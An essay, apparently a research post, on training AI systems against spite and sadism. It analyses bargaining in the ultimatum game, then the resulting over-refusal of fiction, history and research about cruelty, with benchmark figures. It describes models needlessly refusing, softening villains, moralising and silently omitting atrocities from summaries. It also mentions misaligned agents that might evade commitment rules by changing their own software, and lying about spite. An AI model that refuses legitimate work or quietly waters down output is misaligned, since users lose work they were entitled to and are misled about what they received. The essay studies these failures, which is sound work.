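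### How much rivals need to know

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study how preferences evolve. Players act rationally on their own preferences, but only their material success determines which preferences spread. A taste for revenge can then spread even though each act of revenge leaves the avenger materially worse off, if having that taste changes how others behave.

Güth and Yaari assumed that players can recognise each other's preferences. This assumption matters because Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that selection eliminates tough responders from the ultimatum game unless proposers directly observe the responders' commitment to rejecting low offers.

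Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, found an exception. In their model, players know how many vengeful people are in their group but not who they are, and a proposer can offer either half or a very small amount. Rejecting the small offer costs the responder little and the proposer a lot, so in a small group it can put vengeful players ahead of their competitors. If the small offer is 5% of the total, vengefulness spreads in groups of fewer than 20. In larger groups that start out mostly selfish, selfishness prevails.

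Rivals' knowledge can affect bargaining even when it is imperfect. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) simulated a population in which proposers sometimes learn the smallest offer a responder will accept. As this became more common, responders evolved to demand more. Proposers who didn't know their responder's minimum also began to offer more, because they had to expect some rejections. When proposers always knew the minimum, they did best by offering exactly that.

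### Whether removing spite would weaken an AI

Macé and colleagues worry that misaligned competitors would offer worse deals to aligned AIs that they saw as less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, partly because competitors may not know what determines an AI's preferences.

This is a good reply if one developer quietly changes one agent. Suppose rivals can't tell agents apart, but believe that a share p have s at 0.5 and the rest have no spite. Every agent accepts an offer of a third, which leaves the rival with two thirds. Only the unspiteful agents accept an offer of almost nothing, so that offer earns the rival about 1 − p on average. The rival therefore offers everyone a third as long as p is above one third. An agent that has secretly lost its spite still gets this offer, and it can also accept lower offers that it would once have rejected.

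The reply is weaker if many developers remove spite and rivals find out. Suppose the share of spiteful agents falls from 40% to 30%, and rivals now do better by offering almost nothing. The unspiteful agents lose nearly all their earnings, and the remaining spiteful agents reject these offers, so 30% of deals fail, compared with none before. A partial reduction in spite could cause more conflict than no reduction, at least until the remaining spite was gone or rivals adjusted their offers. This result depends on rivals knowing the share fairly accurately and making a single final offer. Real negotiators could make another offer after a refusal.

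Macé and colleagues also suggest that other agents may have made commitments that don't depend on how spiteful the AI is. If a rival has committed to offering 0.1 whatever it learns, an agent with s at 0.5 gets nothing and an agent without spite gets 0.1. In this case, training against spite would help the agent and avoid the waste that occurs when two stubborn parties meet. In a different bargaining game, where both players make demands, Poulsen found that tough behaviour survives and that almost all of the surplus may go to waste.

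But this protection could be temporary, because a rival may have chosen its commitment to suit spiteful opponents. If it learned to offer a third because agents used to reject smaller offers, it will keep doing so only until its developers retrain it against agents that accept anything.

The last reply is that training against spite matters mostly when alignment fails, so the AI that gets worse offers will probably be misaligned. People have little reason to mind if a misaligned AI gets a bad deal, and they gain if the other party is an aligned AI. Developers have to train an AI before they know whether it is aligned, but a fully aligned AI should also lose little, because its operator could tell it to reject low offers. The worry is most serious for an AI that shares some human values but doesn't reliably follow instructions, because its losses would matter to people and they might have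 no other way to get it to reject low offers.

### If AI systems can inspect one another

AI systems might be able to examine each other's training records or internal activity, which human negotiators cannot do. This would undermine the argument that rivals can't tell whether an agent is spiteful. A rival that could measure an agent's spite would offer an unspiteful agent almost nothing, however many other agents were spiteful.

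Refusing inspection might not help. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that responders with a high minimum acceptable offer want proposers to know it, while those with a low minimum would rather hide it. If inspection were easy, agents with a high minimum would allow it, and rivals could infer that an agent that refused had a low one. An agent could falsely claim to be spiteful, but a rival with access to its training records might recognize the lie, and developers who had trained the agent to be honest wouldn't want it to lie.

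A training record would show that developers had tried to remove the spite, but not that they had succeeded. If spite can survive training, a rival that offers almost nothing risks losing the whole deal. If the agent's s can only be 0 or 0.5, the rival should still offer a third when it thinks the chance that training failed is more than one in three. Inspecting the agent's internal activity could reduce this uncertainty, though that evidence can also be misleading.

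Inspection would also make it easier to bargain firmly without spite. A rival that can verify that an agent's software rejects every offer below a third has the same reason to offer a third as it would if the agent were spiteful.

### Standing firm without spite

Some people reject unfair offers even when rejecting them doesn't hurt the other person. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* describes an experiment in which responders who rejected an offer earned nothing, but the proposer still kept their share. Between 30% and 40% of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60% to 70% in the standard game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection. A purely spiteful person would have accepted, since rejecting cost them money without hurting the proposer. The study attributes the rejections to emotions such as anger or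 moral disgust, which can commit people to refusing.

In the standard game, too, most of those who insist on equality seem to care about fairness. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (2014), Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues tested 754 adults from one city and 623 students. Participants played the ultimatum game and also divided €20 with someone who could not refuse. Among those who rejected every unequal offer, 70% to 72% gave away half of the €20, while 15% to 17% gave nothing. Those who gave nothing look spiteful, because people who only wanted money would have accepted any positive offer. The experiment doesn't rule out that some of the fair-minded people also wanted revenge on unfair proposers.

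For an AI agent, the simplest substitute for spite is a fixed rule. The company could deny its agent the authority to accept less than a third and let rivals verify this. Like spite, the rule would prevent a deal if an uninformed rival offered a quarter, but the company could announce the rule in advance and change it if too many deals failed.

The rule would also do much less harm than spite in other situations. In the first section's example, an agent with s at 0.5 is spiteful enough to destroy its rival's goods without provocation. An agent that only follows a rule about minimum offers would not.

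A rule of rejecting low offers works only if the agent follows it even when accepting would leave it better off. Frank's theory has a similar problem. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that the theory relies on a version of "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that rational agents can stick to a policy even when breaking it would benefit them, and that this idea has met devastating criticism. Developers can partly avoid the problem by making the agent's software unable to accept low offers. This is harder if the agent can change its own software or get someone else to approve the deal, and developers may have little control over a misaligned agent. "Updateless" policies, which Macé and colleagues consider for punishment, would have the same problem.

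The company could sign a contract to pay a third party 0.4 whenever its agent accepts less than a third, so that accepting 0.2 would leave it worse off than walking away. Dutta (2024) models bargaining in which commitment comes from costly concessions like this. The players either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and wait until one of them makes a costly concession. Binding contracts can therefore waste resources too, even if neither side wants to hurt the other.

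Reputation may be enough when an agent expects more deals. Suppose a rival offers 0.1. If the agent accepts, it will get 0.1 in every later deal as well, but if it refuses, it will get a third from then on. With probability δ of another deal after each one, refusing pays if

(1/3 − 0.1) × δ ÷ (1 − δ) > 0.1

which is true whenever δ is above 0.3. Here an agent that cares only about its own profit should refuse, and its rivals have good reason to believe that it will. In a final deal, or one that nobody else will hear about, reputation gives it no reason to refuse.

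These alternatives suggest that developers could remove an agent's general spite without leaving it defenceless, as long as they also gave it a visible and reliable way to refuse bad offers.

### Why sadism is less useful

Buhler argues that spite, unlike sadism, may sometimes be desirable, for example to stop other agents from systematically bullying an AI. It might therefore make sense to reduce sadism but not spite.

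The ultimatum game supports part of this argument. Any rival with goals can believe that a spiteful agent would refuse a low offer, because refusing would frustrate those goals. Sadism doesn't strengthen an agent's bargaining position against software that feels nothing, because it gives the agent no reason to reject a low offer. A sadistic agent's threats against people could be believable, but only because it would welcome their suffering, which is what developers most want to prevent.

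It may be hard to reduce spite or sadism without reducing the other. A reader's comment on the essay by Macé and colleagues cites a 2018 study in which spitefulness and sadism correlated at 0.59 across 1,261 people. If the traits are also linked in AI systems, training against sadism could also reduce the lowest offer an agent will accept. Developers could check for this by having copies of the agent play the ultimatum game before and after the training, against rivals that the developers describe as having no feelings.

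## Refusing fiction, history and research about cruelty

Anti-malevolence training could also affect novelists, historians and researchers who ask AI assistants for help with material about cruelty. A model that has learned not to be cruel may start to avoid the subject of cruelty too. This would be over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a merchant burns down a rival's warehouse and enjoys the rival's despair. The merchant is spiteful and sadistic, but an assistant can write the scene without wanting anyone to suffer, and refusing protects nobody.

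Most of the evidence on over-refusal comes from ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse many kinds of harmful requests. Nobody appears to have measured how much training against spite or sadism would add to over-refusal.

### How words come to stand in for intent

A developer who trains a model to refuse to help with cruelty will use many examples that contain words such as "torture" and "burn". The model can fit these examples by learning to recognise people who want to hurt someone, or by learning to refuse when those words appear. If the training data contains few harmless requests with the same words, both solutions score equally well, and the second is easier to learn.

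*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) attributed many needless refusals to this kind of "lexical overfitting". One version of Llama 2 refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers, on the grounds that strategies for beating someone were inappropriate. Other researchers have since exploited the weakness to build tests. *EVOREFUSE* (2025), for example, used a language model to add violent phrases to harmless instructions so that other models would refuse them.

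Grading can make the problem worse. Suppose a grader takes off 10 points for a harmful answer and 1 point for a needless refusal. If the chance that a request is malicious is p, refusing gives the better average score when

10p > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The model therefore learns to refuse some requests that are legitimate nine times out of ten. That is the right policy if a harmful answer really does ten times as much damage as a needless refusal. But if the grader takes off nothing for needless refusals, refusing is the safest reply to any request with the slightest chance of being malicious.

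A grader looking for spite could also mistakenly penalise the novelist's scene, because the merchant's words are spiteful even though the assistant is only writing them for a character.

### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Even an accurate filter can make more wrong refusals than right ones. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests that mention cruelty, and 1% are malicious. A filter that stops 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the rest would correctly refuse 950 requests and wrongly refuse 4,950.

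| | Requests | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 99,000 | 4,950 | 94,050 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,900 | 94,100 |

Of the 5,900 refusals, 4,950 (84%) are mistakes, because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1. If 10% of requests were malicious, the same filter would refuse 9,500 malicious requests and 4,500 legitimate ones, so only 32% of its refusals would be mistakes. A filter that works tolerably on a service that attracts abuse could therefore work badly in a writing tool for novelists.

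Whether the filter is too strict depends on how much harm each malicious request could do, so the 84% doesn't prove that it is. Suppose a stricter setting would stop 99% of malicious requests but also 10% of legitimate ones. It would stop 40 more malicious requests and 4,950 more legitimate ones, or about 124 extra legitimate requests for each extra malicious one. This could be worthwhile if the malicious users wanted help building a weapon. It is much harder to justify for scenes in novels, since a malicious reader can do very little with a description of a gloating merchant.

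### Failures that don't look like refusals

An assistant can spoil the novelist's scene without refusing to write it. It might make the merchant suddenly feel guilty, or have the rival's workers put out the fire and the two men reconcile. It might skip from the first spark to the following morning. Or it might write everything the novelist asked for and then add a paragraph about how serious arson is.

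Tests vary in how many of these failures they catch. Röttger and colleagues counted a reply as a partial refusal if it combined refusing with answering. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) defines refusal more broadly, also counting answers that withhold the core of what the user wanted or dwell on risks instead of addressing the request.

Moralising is easy to miss. In an example from *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a user asks how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. The model gives some game advice, then warns that such actions might violate safety policies on promoting violence. The language model judging the reply classified it as a normal answer.

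Detecting softened villains requires a different kind of test, such as *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which measures how well models keep to an assigned role and counts a hostile character who turns friendly as a failure. It also marks a model down for lecturing about policy when a short pause in character would do. But under its rules the model should ease off when a player signals discomfort, and one sample rule calls for menace through implication and consequence instead of graphic detail. Softening is therefore a fault only when it goes against what the user wants. Softening may explain some of the low scores that Yi and colleagues reported for models playing villains.

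None of these tests is designed to catch a forced happy ending. A reply could have one even if the merchant stays in character until the last few lines and there are no warnings.

Silent changes can do more damage than refusals, because a user who receives a refusal knows to look elsewhere. The novelist will notice if the warehouse is still standing, but a historian who asks for a summary of 300 pages of testimony about torture may not notice that the worst acts are missing, and the omission could end up in published work. The study of criminal court summaries described earlier found omissions of this kind.

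### Over-refusal rates since 2023

*XSTest* contains 250 safe questions that look like unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of them.

A year later, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, then used three other models to remove any that still seemed harmful, which left 80,000 prompts. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of them, though newer models generally did better than their predecessors. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

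In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten benchmarks in August 2026. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused in its own words. The first three benchmarks contain harmless prompts and the last contains harmful ones.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
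|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

These models have almost solved *XSTest*, where 0.4% is a single question, but they still refuse many prompts in the harder sets. The three models that refused the most harmless prompts in FalseReject also refused the most harmful ones in StrongREJECT, so some of the trade-off that Cui and colleagues found seems to remain.

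The figures for Opus 5 leave out prompts blocked by a separate classifier, which can stop a request before or while the model answers. Retraining the model's character would not reduce these blocks. The classifier blocked another 17.4% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, nearly three quarters of the needless refusals there, along with 13.0% of the prompts in FalseReject and 16.3% of those in StrongREJECT.

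Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals used an identical sentence, while newer models give more varied reasons, so searching for stock phrases is no longer reliable. Jordan found that this method gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, which often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway, while two judge models gave 20.9%. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judge models gave 11.5%.

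Developers' own tests, which use different prompts, give far lower rates. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, gives a rate of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Jordan's results agree with this if you exclude the classifier's blocks.

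The result of the base-rate example depends heavily on the false refusal rate. At 0.23%, the filter would make about 230 mistakes alongside its 950 correct refusals, so only 19% of its refusals would be wrong. At 15.7%, Opus 5's rate on FalseReject, it would make over 15,000 mistakes, and 94% of its refusals would be wrong. FalseReject contains prompts that tend to provoke refusals, so its rates are probably too high for ordinary users, but a novelist who writes about cruelty every day might face a rate between the two.

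### Cases from fiction, history and research

*XSTest* reports some of the clearest refusals of fiction. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of 25 questions with an obviously safe setting, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. A Mistral model with a safety prompt refused to help a film director blow up a fake hospital.

The newer models' near-perfect scores on *XSTest* are weak evidence that they write cruel characters well, because the test consists of one-sentence questions. *OR-Bench* doesn't measure this well either, because Cui and colleagues used a model to rewrite their prompts and told it to avoid fictional settings.

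The best evidence on history is a set of 25 questions in *XSTest* about events such as the Trail of Tears, the forced removal of Native Americans from their lands in the 1830s. Llama 2 fully refused eight of these questions with its original system prompt but only one without it. GPT-4 and the Mistral models answered all of them. This looks like a fault in one old system prompt rather than a general problem with history. But the questions were easy. A harder test might ask a model to translate a torturer's confession or write a slave trader's letter for a museum exhibition.

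Researchers who study abuse have run into refusals while building datasets. Cui and colleagues needed harmful prompts as raw material for *OR-Bench*, but safety-trained models such as GPT-4 were unsuitable for writing them, so they used an open model with fewer restrictions. They also tried using Claude 3 Opus to judge which prompts were harmless, but found it too conservative. An overcautious judge can ruin a dataset. If 1% of the messages in a dataset are abusive and a model is as accurate as the filter in the base-rate example, 84% of the messages it labels abusive will be harmless.

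Claude Opus 4.5's needless refusals mostly involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Refusals about trafficking could affect people who study modern slavery.

Researchers who study malevolence in AI also need cruel text. They use a model's own evil replies to find the direction in its activations that corresponds to "evil". A developer who trained a model never to write anything malicious might therefore find it harder to check whether the model was still malicious.

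Another of Jordan's experiments suggests that newer models don't avoid these subjects altogether. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, that models sometimes refused. When these were rewritten to ask only for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. Jordan would have expected about 29 if the rewriting had made no difference.

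This helps a historian who wants to know how a massacre happened. It helps a novelist less, because a novelist needs the text itself, and somebody could actually send a kidnapper's letter written for a thriller.

### What developers' rules allow

The published rules of both OpenAI and Anthropic permit a good deal of cruelty in fiction and scholarship. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows extreme gore only in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. A model may discuss hateful or extremist material critically or factually. In one example, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The model should quote it, label it as propaganda and explain the harm. Quoting it without context would break the rules.

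Another OpenAI rule helps researchers who need to label abuse. The model should translate, summarise or classify sensitive text that a user supplies, even if it would not normally produce such text. OpenAI reasons that transforming the text adds little risk because the user already has it. It lists content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses. But the model should not add new prohibited material, even for research that seems legitimate, so a researcher could have it label 10,000 hateful messages but not write more to train a classifier.

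OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about capabilities, not violence.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgement. The faults it says Claude should avoid include refusing to engage with fiction, judging requests by superficial features, moralising without being asked and giving a watered-down answer without saying so. Claude should make it clear when it decides not to help fully, which would at least warn the historian that a summary was incomplete.

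Anthropic recognises that creative work can explore torture, abuse and crime from complex perspectives. Companies that build products on Claude can ask it to depict violence in fiction, but Claude may still hold back if, for example, the user seems to be a child. Work on history and research has limits too. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to play controversial figures in ways that could hurt people and embarrass the company, which might rule out some classroom role-play. Claude also shouldn't write sexual material about children, even for someone who says it will train a system to detect it.

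These rules describe what the companies want, and their models don't always comply. OpenAI calls its own document partly a target for future behaviour.

### When caution is reasonable

People do use fiction as a pretext for harmful requests. When Cui and colleagues first asked a model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, it often set them in a film and left the dangerous question intact. Readers can follow harmful instructions outside the story, so a fictional setting alone can't make them safe. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using it "as a shield".

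The same is true of claims about research. A model usually can't check whether a user is a historian, and if claiming to be one were enough to get any content, malicious users would claim it too.

This argument supports caution about particular details, but not about cruelty as a subject. The merchant's scene needs malice, a fire and a ruined rival, but not a reliable method of arson. A developer could ask what someone could do with the text if the story were removed. Most cruel scenes would leave nothing useful, because their force comes from what the characters want and feel.

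Some harms don't depend on instructions, however. A vivid scene of abuse could distress a child, and a user could ask for a story that humiliates a real classmate. The harm in these cases depends more on the audience or the target than on the level of violence, so a filter for violent words alone would be a poor safeguard.

### Reducing needless refusals

Crude changes to a model's caution that make it answer fewer unsafe requests tend to make it refuse more safe ones, and vice versa. Adding a safety prompt to the Mistral model in *XSTest* made it answer fewer unsafe requests but raised its full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%. The same trade-off appeared in the study of court summaries, when researchers removed a model's tendency to refuse.

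More careful training can reduce harmful responses without making a model refuse many more harmless requests. Between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response rose from 97.27% to 98.76%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.05% to 0.08%, a difference within the margin of error. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.04% of harmless requests related to child safety, compared with 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6, while its overall results on child safety were comparable to those of earlier models.

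Progress has been less even in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tests much more reliably than the previous version, but also refused more harmless ones. For the more capable Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. That choice makes sense where a single mistake could do great damage, but it would suit fiction about cruelty poorly because most mistakes there would do little harm.

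Developers who train against spite and sadism could borrow the design of *XSTest*, which pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that differ by only a few words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. One training example could ask for the scene with the merchant, and the preferred reply would be a convincing scene. Its partner could ask for help burning down a real competitor's warehouse, and the preferred reply would be a refusal. Since the two requests share most of their vocabulary, the model would have to learn to tell them apart by intent.

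Research on inoculation prompting suggests that training a model to write convincing villains is less likely to make it malicious when the prompt openly asks for the cruelty. Developers would still need to check that a model trained this way doesn't turn cruel whenever someone mentions a story.

Developers would also need to measure over-refusal before and after the training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which gives models a character from the start of pretraining, includes such a check and counts indirect refusals as well as direct ones. For anti-malevolence training, the check should ask the model to write long scenes, summarize historical documents and label abusive messages. Novelists could compare scenes from the trained model with scenes from a copy given unrelated training, without being told which model wrote which, and say which villain they would keep. Historians could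 compare each model's summaries with the original documents and count the acts of cruelty left out.
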